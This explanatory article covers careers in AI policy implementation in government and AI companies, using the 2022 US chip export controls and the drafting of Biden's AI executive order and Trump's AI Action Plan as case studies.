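# Careers in implementing AI policy in government and AI companies

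## What these careers are and the argument for them

People who work in AI policy implementation write, negotiate and carry out the rules for artificial intelligence. Many work in government, including ministries, agencies, legislatures and the offices that support a president or prime minister. The rest work at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these employees draft and apply their company's own safety rules, and others deal with governments on its behalf. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has since 2019 encouraged people who worry about the long-term effects of AI to seek these jobs. It has published a detailed case for this path and much of the case against it.

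Implementation means turning a law, an order or a company commitment into working rules, budgets, tests and enforcement. The work includes drafting text, such as the clause that sets which developers a bill covers and above what size, and negotiating it with other agencies, parties or countries. It also includes finding and briefing the people who will run a programme, testing models for dangerous abilities, and acting when a firm breaks a rule. A university researcher or a campaigner can propose or demand a threshold above which a chip needs an export licence, but only an official can write it into the regulation and then refuse the licence. People often move between government and outside organisations, though. Contractors such as RAND, a large research organisation, do much of the analysis that agencies use, and 80,000 Hours notes in *AI policy in the US government* that many career officials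 spend time at such places, for instance while their party is out of power.

### The posts, and the power that goes with them

What someone in one of these jobs can do depends a good deal on who hired them and who can fire them. The table uses American posts. Other governments have close counterparts, though many divide posts between appointees and permanent officials differently.

| Post | Who hires | Who directs the work | Who can end it |
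|---|---|---|---|
| Elected member of a legislature | Voters | Nobody formally; party leaders and voters apply pressure | Voters at the next election; very rarely the chamber, by expulsion |
| Personal staff | The member | The member, across all subjects | The member, at any time; voters, indirectly, by unseating the member |
| Committee staff | The committee's chair, or its senior minority member | The same person, on the committee's own subjects | The same person; a change of majority also costs jobs |
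| Political appointee | The president or an agency head; the Senate confirms the most senior | The White House and the agency head | The president, at any time; appointees normally leave with the administration |
| Career civil servant | An agency, on merit | The agency's leaders, under successive governments | The agency, for cause or through staff cuts |
| Company policy or safety-framework staff | The company | Executives, and above them the board | The company |

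An American administration has roughly 4,000 political appointees, nearly all of whom need ties to the party in power. 80,000 Hours rates their posts as more influential than civil service ones because appointees set direction. Civil servants mostly carry out what appointees decide, but they stay on after the election. How well merit-based hiring protects them is disputed. 80,000 Hours reports in its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, that some analysts think recent Trump administration policies bring political vetting into the hiring of permanent officials.

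Congressional staff almost always work for one party. Personal staff help constituents with their problems and cover a broad range of policy subjects, while committee staff specialise and write more of the bills. In companies, the most important document is often the safety framework, the published rules for which tests and safeguards apply as the company's models become more dangerous. Executives can amend the framework and dismiss the staff who write it.

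Posts also differ in the kind of power they carry. Formal power is legal authority to decide, spend, permit or forbid. For example, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, can stop an American company from selling advanced AI chips abroad. Informal power is the ability to influence people who hold legal authority by coordinating them, persuading them or choosing what they discuss. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose staff brought agencies together on methods for evaluating AI and managing its risks. The staff helped shape how agencies spent their money without controlling it.

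### Career capital and policy windows

Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person get more influential posts later, and use them. The general definition in 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* also includes financial resources, since savings let people take risks or wait for the right opening. Contacts matter a lot in policy work. An intern who answers phones in a congressional office learns little about AI but a lot about who decides what, and 80,000 Hours thinks such a job may advance a career faster than an AI job that doesn't teach this. Reputation can also limit a career, because a donation to one party's candidate can shut the donor out of posts under the other.

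A policy window is a short period in which change is possible because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The term comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the political scientist John Kingdon asked why some subjects reach the government's agenda and others never do. Kingdon defined it as "an opportunity for advocates of proposals to push their pet solutions" or to draw attention to their special problems.

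Kingdon described three streams that flow through government at the same time, largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, perhaps because of a disaster, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, analysts, academics and officials develop proposals, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from organised interests and shifts in public mood. Signé (2026) explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that a subject gets its chance when the three streams meet. A crisis can bring them together, and so can what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy entrepreneur as someone who invests a great deal of time, energy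 and resources in change, and who shows that a favoured solution fits a problem already under discussion.

*The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) begins with a remark from a policy analyst, quoted by Kingdon, who compared advocates to surfers waiting for the big wave. A surfer who isn't ready to paddle when it arrives will miss it. Political opportunities can also end before advocates can use them. American polls have put support for universal background checks on gun buyers above 90%, and the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* cites jumps of up to 20% in support for stricter gun laws after a mass shooting. Public interest then generally fades within a month, long before a bill could pass, so the political conditions have not lasted long enough, even with a problem and a proposal both present.

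Kingdon's theory was about how issues get onto the agenda, which is only part of the way to a law. Signé describes a later refinement by Herweg and colleagues (2015), who separate an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether it passes. The two windows require different skills, so an expert who can explain a danger persuasively may have nothing to offer when a proposal needs more votes.

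### The argument, premise by premise

Four premises recur across 80,000 Hours' guides, though it does not set them out as a formal argument: a few institutions will govern AI, they make their decisions in short windows, ideas succeed or fail in implementation, and decision makers defer to staff they trust. On this view, someone who wants to affect the outcome should join one of these institutions early.

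The premise about a few institutions rests mainly on the reach of the US federal government, which has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours expects it to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world. Only about 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President, which oversees an executive branch of about three million. A few large states also matter, because big companies often treat those states' rules as national standards. The premise doesn't identify which part of government will matter, and 80,000 Hours concedes in *Working in US AI policy* (2019) that being in the right part at the right time takes either luck or foresight about how disputes over jurisdiction will end. The premise would be false if authority over AI ended up so scattered among agencies, states, courts and foreign governments that no small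 set of posts mattered, or if companies settled the important questions before officials could address them.

80,000 Hours uses historical examples to support the claim that windows for changing policy are short. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which widened government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed meat-safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the slaughterhouses. Both are successes picked after the fact, which makes it easy to find windows. The third example fits the claim less well because restrictions on cigarette advertising came, by 80,000 Hours' count, nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, which looks more like a long campaign than a short window.

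Research on policy windows is also less tidy than the metaphor suggests. DeLeo and colleagues report that Kingdon's book has been cited more than 30,000 times, but they also report a long-standing complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on definitions, so the theory's popularity is weak evidence that it is right. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, suggests that windows vary in size and may be harder to exploit than the success stories imply. The case for preparation gets some support from Birkland (1998), which, according to Signé, showed that a disaster does not open a window automatically and that much depends on whether organised groups are already prepared to act. Signé also summarises work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who argue that the largest technology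 companies now work on problems, proposals and politics at the same time and do not need to wait for a window. If AI rules come mostly from continuous bargaining of this kind, and a competent latecomer could join it at no disadvantage, then the premise about windows is false.

80,000 Hours uses the American opioid epidemic to show why implementation matters. Voters in the 2010s broadly wanted federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. Deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase. 80,000 Hours concludes that wanting regulation doesn't guarantee useful regulation, and that the skills needed to get details right, steer a text through rival agencies and write language that holds up are often scarcer than good ideas.

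The example fits that lesson only loosely. Even perfect administration of a prescription law would not have reached the fentanyl trade, so the laws failed at least as much because of what they targeted as because of how they were carried out. The case does support the need for people who keep adjusting a rule as the danger changes, and with AI the danger may change within months. In any case, political scientists have studied the gap between adopted policies and their results at length. The premise would be false if the wording of a law or order largely determined its effects, whoever carried it out, or if those effects depended on forces that no implementer could influence.

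Junior jobs are attractive on the premise that politicians defer to staff they trust. 80,000 Hours argues that politicians cannot study every subject that reaches them, so they rely on specialists to shape their priorities as well as to carry them out. The evidence comes largely from interviews. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could name an occasion when they had done a lot of good, but it could not check their stories and took them mainly as proof that such employees *feel* influential. Several said they had more often stopped an accidentally harmful policy than started a good one, which is not the kind of influence most newcomers imagine and is harder for outsiders to see. The premise would be false if leaders based their decisions on party, ideology or lobbying and used their staff only to write up the result.

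The argument also assumes that nobody can acquire the necessary trust and knowledge quickly. 80,000 Hours notes that long-time biosecurity specialists suddenly became sought-after advisers when COVID-19 struck, and warns that people who switch to a subject after it becomes prominent may be too late. But presidents regularly appoint people straight from industry, universities and think tanks. If these late arrivals do as well as people who spent years in government, or if early entrants lose their posts after an election before their experience is needed, there is little reason to go in early.

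The argument for working at a company is similar. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) observes that staff who design safety policies have access to the models and to the people who build them. In *What should you do next?*, a page for OpenAI employees, 80,000 Hours tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". The differences are that one employer holds all the formal power, and that most jobs at such a company speed up the technology whose risks the employee may have come to reduce.

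This reasoning applies whether or not someone wants stricter rules. An official who believes that regulation will stifle a valuable technology has the same reason to get in early.

### How the advice changed

In 2019, 80,000 Hours said there was "room for hundreds of people to build expertise and career capital" in roles that might one day let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. It had talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several advisers and researchers. It had also hired a specialist to help Americans enter these careers.

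The July 2023 revision of the 2019 article bases its figure of "hundreds" on the assumption that at least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in advanced AI, and that each should have someone who understands it. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, filling 20 posts takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 entrants. Both inputs are guesses, and halving the chance to 5% would double the number of entrants needed to 400. 80,000 Hours adds that the calculation ignores what those people could have done instead, and that each extra expert would matter less than the one before.

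The revised article expects the median entrant to have little social impact and recommends the path for its small chance of a very large one. To have that impact, a person must be in the right place at the right time and have the foresight to act well. AI must also have large upsides or downsides, and the problems of coordinating companies and countries must be solvable but not so easy that they would be solved anyway. Finally, there must be critical junctures, moments after which a course is hard to reverse. The revision also softened the summary by changing "there is room" to "there is potentially room" and "a chance" of little impact to "a significant chance".

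Interest in regulation had grown by 2023, and 80,000 Hours wrote that year that the attention following the release of ChatGPT might be opening opportunities for policy on catastrophic risks. Yet it advised readers who could get a policy job at a leading AI company to prefer it to a similarly senior one in Washington. It thought companies mattered more to AI development in the near term, had fewer senior people and offered a fairly easy route into government later. When it updated its article on jobs at AI companies in August 2024, its overall verdict on them was "it's complicated".

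The November 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours ranks Senate offices above House offices, committees above personal offices, and the majority above the minority, all else equal. It also highlights the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments, and a few big states. It advises readers who expect the main decisions within three to five years to favour quick routes in over long degrees. Three months later, the 80,000 Hours newsletter post *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* urged readers to choose roles carefully because some are far more promising than others.

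This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the older article also listed the small odds among its arguments against. The odds are now in the headline, and the question has changed from how many people should take these jobs to which jobs are worth taking. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours still holds that, for people who suit it, government work on AI "may be the best way for you to have a social impact". It also advises them to be comfortable with not knowing whether they are doing good, since even someone who helped to enact a policy may find it hard to tell whether the policy was beneficial.

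## The 2022 chip export controls: researchers who became officials

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. By then several people who had studied such controls at a Washington research centre were working in the White House. Their careers are closer than most to the path that 80,000 Hours recommends.

### The research centre and its alumni

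Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder that also backed much of the early research on catastrophic risks from AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, until 2018. CSET began studying the chip supply chain early. Training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computation, and a few companies in a few countries make the chips and the equipment for producing them. Governments can therefore control chips more easily than software or ideas.

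Much of this work came from Saif Khan, a research fellow who had studied physics and had a background in intellectual property law, according to China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*. The papers came quickly, as the references in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* show. In April 2020, Khan and Carrick Flynn published one through the Brookings Institution on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Later that year, Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* surveyed the controls that already existed. His main policy brief followed in January 2021, and a study of China's progress in chipmaking equipment, with Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson, in March.

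The Biden administration began hiring from CSET as soon as it took office in January 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow there who had served on the National Security Council staff under Obama, returned to the council as senior director for technology and national security. He stayed until January 2025 and then joined Anthropic. Matheny arrived in March 2021 as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, and left in July 2022 to run RAND, three months before the rule came out. Khan became a director on the council's technology team in 2021. Later in the administration he moved to the Commerce Department as senior adviser to the secretary on critical and emerging technologies. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's research on cybersecurity and AI, also joined the White House in 2021 and worked on the 2023 AI order.

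Matheny and Chhabra were returning to government, so for them CSET was partly a place to wait and prepare while the other party governed. Khan is a better example of someone whose research qualified them for the job.

### What Khan proposed and what the rule did

Khan (2021) set out a two-stage argument as a decision tree in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The United States and its allies should first deny China the equipment, materials and software needed to build advanced chip factories, so that China would have to keep importing advanced chips. They could then use that dependence to block particular uses, such as military AI and mass surveillance, while still allowing ordinary trade in chips.

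Khan compared four possible cut-offs for the first stage. Engineers label each generation of chipmaking in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Blocking tools for chips at 45 nm and below would have put at risk a Chinese market he projected at $9.6 billion for 2021, and China already had substantial capacity at that level. A 5 nm cut-off would have cost toolmakers nothing but changed little, because China had no factories at that level. At 16 nm, the market at risk was $1.1 billion, and China was making no comprehensive effort to build its own tools. The chips China could still make would cost about five times as much as state-of-the-art chips for the same work.

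| | Khan's brief, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese chip factories | Refuse licences by default | Refusal by default for Chinese-owned factories making advanced chips |
| Cut-off for logic chips, which do the calculating | 28 or 16 nm as the most sustainable options | 16 or 14 nm, with separate limits for memory chips |
| Know-how | Control technical data, so that foreign firms cannot repair tools | Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories |
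| Allies | Act with the other producing countries, or not at all | The US acted alone, then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands |
| AI chips | Permit civilian sales; refuse military, state and abusive users | Licence needed for sales to China, with refusal by default for Chinese firms |
| Cloud computing | Vet and license very large purchases | No control |

The rule's equipment controls were close to what Khan had recommended, but its AI chip controls, which drew the most attention, went well beyond his recommendations. He had warned that broad chip controls could do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry, because private Chinese buyers spent far more on foreign chips than the Chinese government spent on subsidies. He made a narrow exception for AI chips, proposing that exporters report who bought them and that governments then restrict buyers who developed AI dangerously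 or for military use.

One reason for going further is that such buyers are hard to identify. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between military and civilian organisations and how American officials struggle to inspect buyers in China. The published rule doesn't indicate whether Khan had changed his mind or lost the argument.

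### How an aim became a rule, and the rule was rewritten

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the White House national security adviser, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies and no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead. Chhabra's team at the National Security Council worked under him, but the council cannot issue export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security can, so it had to translate this aim into chip specifications, lists of machines and grounds for refusing a licence.

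The Bureau mostly used legal tools it already had. According to *Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), using them together was new. One of these tools, the foreign direct product rule, lets Washington require a licence for a chip made abroad with American technology.

The 2022 rule covered only chips with both high processing power and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed matters when thousands of chips train one model together. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by cutting the connection speed of its two restricted chips to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model. CSIS (2025) reports that the Bureau judged the modified chips to have "nearly comparable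 AI model training capability".

In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Bureau closed the gap by measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (performance relative to the chip's size) instead of relying on connection speed. The density measure makes it harder to get around the limit by joining many small chips. The Bureau also blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory, making it better suited to running a finished model than to training one. The Bureau restricted that type of memory in 2024 and the H20 itself in 2025.

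When a rule sets a numerical limit, companies have a reason to make products just below it, so somebody has to keep revising the rule. The chip controls are better evidence that implementation matters than 80,000 Hours' example of the opioid laws, because the wording of a threshold determined which chips Chinese laboratories could buy for a year.

The Bureau's capacity to enforce the controls fell short of their aims. Its officers were each handling an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). In July 2026, nearly four years after the first rule, its enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million a year and 25 officials stationed overseas, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). In that testimony, Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who heads the Bureau, asked Congress for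 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad. Kessler had reason to stress the shortage because he was seeking money, but he also reported progress, with penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

The penalties came late. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, sold its tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021 and pleaded guilty only in July 2025. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, has agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments of its equipment. That case undercuts the prediction in Khan's brief that such machines were unlikely to be diverted because they fill rooms, break easily and need the manufacturer's help to install.

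### The controls after January 2025

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Bureau issued its most ambitious rule, the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen partner countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, while the Bureau would by default refuse licences for China, Russia and a few others. Most remaining countries could buy limited quantities, or more through approved data centres. The rule also tried to stop Chinese firms from getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries.

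The rule lasted four months before the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank critical of the Biden approach, calls the rule's requirements complex and notes that they applied to every country except 18 of America's closest allies. An older, less conspicuous provision survived. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the Bureau confirmed this requirement in May 2026.

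In August 2025 the Bureau approved direct sales of the H20 to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January 2026. Licence applications for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the main 2023 limit of 4,800, are now reviewed case by case instead of being refused by default. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. Khan had written in 2021 that officers reviewing licences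 case by case typically approve them, which leaves a control with little effect.

The officials who carried out the new policy also drew criticism. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), from the office of Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, quotes a Democratic member of the House committee that oversees export controls, who blamed the Bureau's dysfunction on its leaders' distrust of career staff.

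For months the permission made little difference, partly because China required its own import licences. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance was to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this family to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

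In November 2026 the Bureau tightened policy again, issuing a rule without prior public comment to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from using American chips through data centres elsewhere. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after disclosures about his relationship with a business associate whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He has since been reinstated. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the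 company had complied with the controls.

At the start of December 2026, the equipment controls remain in place, and licence applications to sell Nvidia's newest chips in China are still refused by default. H200-class chips are legal to sell there with a licence, although Nvidia has stopped selling them.

### Whether the controls worked

Critics make two complaints. The first is that the controls had gaps. Chinese developers got access to American chips through smuggling, rented computing and Nvidia's redesigns, and the blacklist missed important firms. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make the fast memory that AI chips need, was still off the list in September 2025 and could buy American tools. Even supporters of the policy complain of gaps. Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* describes a letter from the chairmen of two House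 committees asking for stricter equipment controls as China appeared to be making breakthroughs.

The other complaint is that the controls backfired. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral limits "turbocharged" China's effort to do without American toolmakers. Chinese factories turned to domestic and third-country suppliers, so American firms lost revenue and therefore money for research. Khan had warned of much the same result if the United States acted without its allies.

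CSIS also published a reply, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which compares chipmaking tools with electric vehicles, where no such controls held China back. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers, which now provide more than 95% of its parts. On this view, China replaces foreign suppliers whenever it can, and its progress in chipmaking tools has been slower because they are hard to make. Beijing had also set its goal of leading in every part of the chip industry back in 2014, long before the controls. IAPS, a think tank that favours the controls, published *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, which holds that the equipment controls significantly set back China's production of AI chips.

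The comparison with electric vehicles weakens the claim that the controls *caused* China's drive for independence, but they may still have sped it up, and neither side can observe what China would have built without them. The two complaints can both be true, since the threat of being cut off may push Chinese firms to build their own chips even while foreign ones keep arriving. The case for the equipment controls looks stronger than the case for the chip controls, mainly because the tools are harder to copy and smuggle.

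### What the researchers added

American policy was moving in this direction before any of the four took office in 2021. The first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and in 2020 extended American licensing to chips that foreign factories made for it with American technology. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew a licence for shipping the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, to China. Abdelhady (2020) noted in January 2020, in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*, that a national commission on AI had recommended equipment controls, preferably with the Netherlands and Japan. Matheny sat on that commission, so its advice is not wholly independent of CSET, but he was one of fifteen members.

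Some tightening after 2021 was therefore likely whoever held these posts. The researchers more plausibly influenced its form. Earlier controls named individual companies, which could reorganise. Huawei, for example, sold its phone brand Honor in 2020, and Honor then bought American technology freely. The 2022 rule instead restricted whole categories of chips and tools across China. Writing such a rule required knowing which machines a 14 nm factory needs and who else sells them, which Khan had studied for two years. His presence probably made the equipment rules more precise, and perhaps brought them forward.

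Even that is an inference from the resemblance between a brief and a regulation. The 16 nm threshold, for instance, is where the structure of the transistor changes, so another competent engineer might well have chosen it, and the Bureau had its own engineers.

Later events support the same conclusion. After Chhabra and Khan left in January 2025, the restrictions on chip sales loosened within a year, while the equipment controls largely stayed. The 2022 rule had left out one proposal from Khan's 2021 brief, a check on Chinese firms' use of chips they could not import. That proposal returned in November 2026 under a Republican administration, after a scandal that involved none of the four.

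## Writing AI policy in the White House under Biden and Trump

Ben Buchanan, one of the CSET researchers who joined the White House in 2021, worked first on the National Security Council's technology staff. He became President Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to an interview on Audioboom. Four months later, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies 150 AI tasks. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July, his White House published a replacement, America's AI Action Plan. Its main drafter was Dean Ball, a think-tank writer with a newsletter who had worked in the White House for about three months.

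Neither document is a law. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it can impose duties on private companies only through a power Congress has already granted. It cannot appropriate money, and the next president can cancel it. The plan is weaker because it consists of recommendations. The staff who wrote each document needed other people to carry it out.

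### Biden's order and the people behind it

Bruce Reed, a deputy White House chief of staff, led the work on the order, though he was not an AI specialist. According to the profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, he had written speeches for Al Gore, directed domestic policy for Bill Clinton and served as Biden's chief of staff when Biden was vice-president. Out of government, he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, and helped write California's 2018 privacy law. Early in the Biden administration, he gave a colleague a handwritten list of technology problems to work on, with AI last. By 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed the public, he was chairing AI meetings three times a week for some of the most senior people in the White House.

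Buchanan was the specialist, having written about machine learning for policymakers since about 2016, before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He worked from the chief of staff's office, which has more influence over agencies than its size suggests. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview six weeks before the administration ended, he said the government moves much faster when the chief of staff cares about something.

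Former President Obama also helped draft the order, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Biden went through it with his staff in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70 (Fortune, 2023). With so many contributors, it is hard to credit any clause to Buchanan, or even to Reed. Biden wanted an order, so he would probably have issued one without either of them, though it might have been less technical.

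### Deadlines and the reporting rule

The order (Federal Register, 2023) mainly worked by giving named officials tasks with deadlines. The Treasury secretary had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. The commerce secretary had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing and testing AI safely, work that involved the new US testing centre. The energy secretary had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether models could help someone build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The secretary had to carry out that plan only as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed, since Congress decides whether an agency can pay for a plan the president demands.

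Section 4.2 went furthest in placing duties on companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Within 90 days, the commerce secretary had to require the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, safety test results and protection against theft, and who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The section gave officials no power to stop a model's release.

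The drafters defined the "largest" models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold was 10^26, or 10^23 for models that were trained mainly on biological sequence data and so might help in designing a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that rate would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. These figures applied until the Commerce Department set its own.

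That job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also writes the chip controls. The Bureau proposed a regulation on 9 September 2024, more than ten months after the order (Inside Government Contracts, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The Bureau kept the 10^26 threshold but narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. A little over four months later, Trump revoked the order, including its instruction to write the regulation.

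The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, argued that Biden had overreached by regulating AI under a statute meant for concrete crises in production and supply chains. Using an old statute let the White House act without waiting for Congress, which had failed to pass even a privacy bill in 2022. It also meant that no AI law supported the reporting requirement when Trump took office.

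### How many tasks agencies completed

After a year, the White House announced that agencies had completed on time all of the more than 100 actions due by then (Axios, 2024). Buchanan repeated the claim in December 2024.

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* checked such claims against public evidence. It confirmed 11 of the 21 tasks due within 90 days that the White House counted as complete, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. The unconfirmed tasks may still have been finished, because agencies varied greatly in how much they disclosed. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 13 tasks on management and hiring and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

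The White House's claim was therefore probably close to the truth, but it was mostly about whether agencies had acted on time. An agency could meet many of the deadlines by publishing guidance, appointing an official or proposing a rule. These are necessary early steps in implementation, but an incoming administration can easily drop most of them.

### How Ball came to write the Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan and to revise or rescind Biden policies that would hinder it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was responsible for drafting the plan, and its director, Michael Kratsios, needed someone to write it.

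Ball did not have a long record in Washington. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball* lists a research fellowship at the Mercatus Center, an advisory role at the National Science Foundation and his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. By his own account, most of his research had been on state and local policy. But he had been a conservative since he was 18, and in November 2024 he had published a proposal for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. When the White House approached him, it told him the job would mostly be leading the drafting. He also had to satisfy the Presidential Personnel Office, whose staff tested whether candidates could predict the president's position on an issue and argue for it.

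Ball joined in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk. He recalls that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version. He worked that fast because he had done most of the research before he arrived. "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Officials sometimes had 20 minutes or an hour to settle a complicated question. His case supports Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready before a window opens, but it counts against the advice to enter government early, because he prepared almost entirely outside government.

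### How a staffer changes the text

Ball's power came mainly from "holding the pen", Washington's term for controlling the working draft. Agencies send comments and demand changes that often conflict, and the person with the draft decides which wording goes in. Ball had neither a high rank nor a budget, but he found that job titles mattered less than he had expected and that colleagues cared more about who could give them a useful answer quickly.

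A White House text normally goes through the interagency process, in which every agency with a stake in the subject reviews the draft, comments on it and eventually approves it. Ball followed this process for the executive orders that accompanied the plan. He had more freedom with the plan because it contained no legal commands, so he split it into pieces. Each agency received only the passages that concerned it and the neighbouring recommendations under the same objective. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout the plan, saw nearly everything. Ball was in effect running 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. He used AI models to simulate agencies' objections in advance, and he visited the agencies in person to win over their leaders.

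Senior officials came next. The other White House offices received the full text about a month before publication and could comment on any of it. Agencies got the whole document only at the very end, and Ball asked them to clear only their own parts.

This was fast and reduced the risk of leaks. But few people outside the White House could notice if recommendations in different chapters conflicted, or point out an agency that Ball had overlooked. Ball complained about permanent officials who sent him memos without context and gave him two hours to approve them, which he considered a way of getting around elected leaders. An agency that saw a few paragraphs of his plan could have made a similar complaint.

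Ball's control as drafter had limits. He favoured a worldwide licensing rule for chip exports that was simpler than Biden's diffusion rule, but he left it out of the plan because the Bureau of Industry and Security writes its own rules. The plan calls only for better enforcement of whatever controls exist. Ball also restricted himself to actions that agencies could take under existing laws and budgets, which made the recommendations easier to clear but ruled out anything that needed Congress. He dropped a planned section on agriculture because he hadn't had time to work out what to recommend.

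Luck helped too. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was running the National Security Council, reorganised it, and most of its unfinished AI work passed to Ball.

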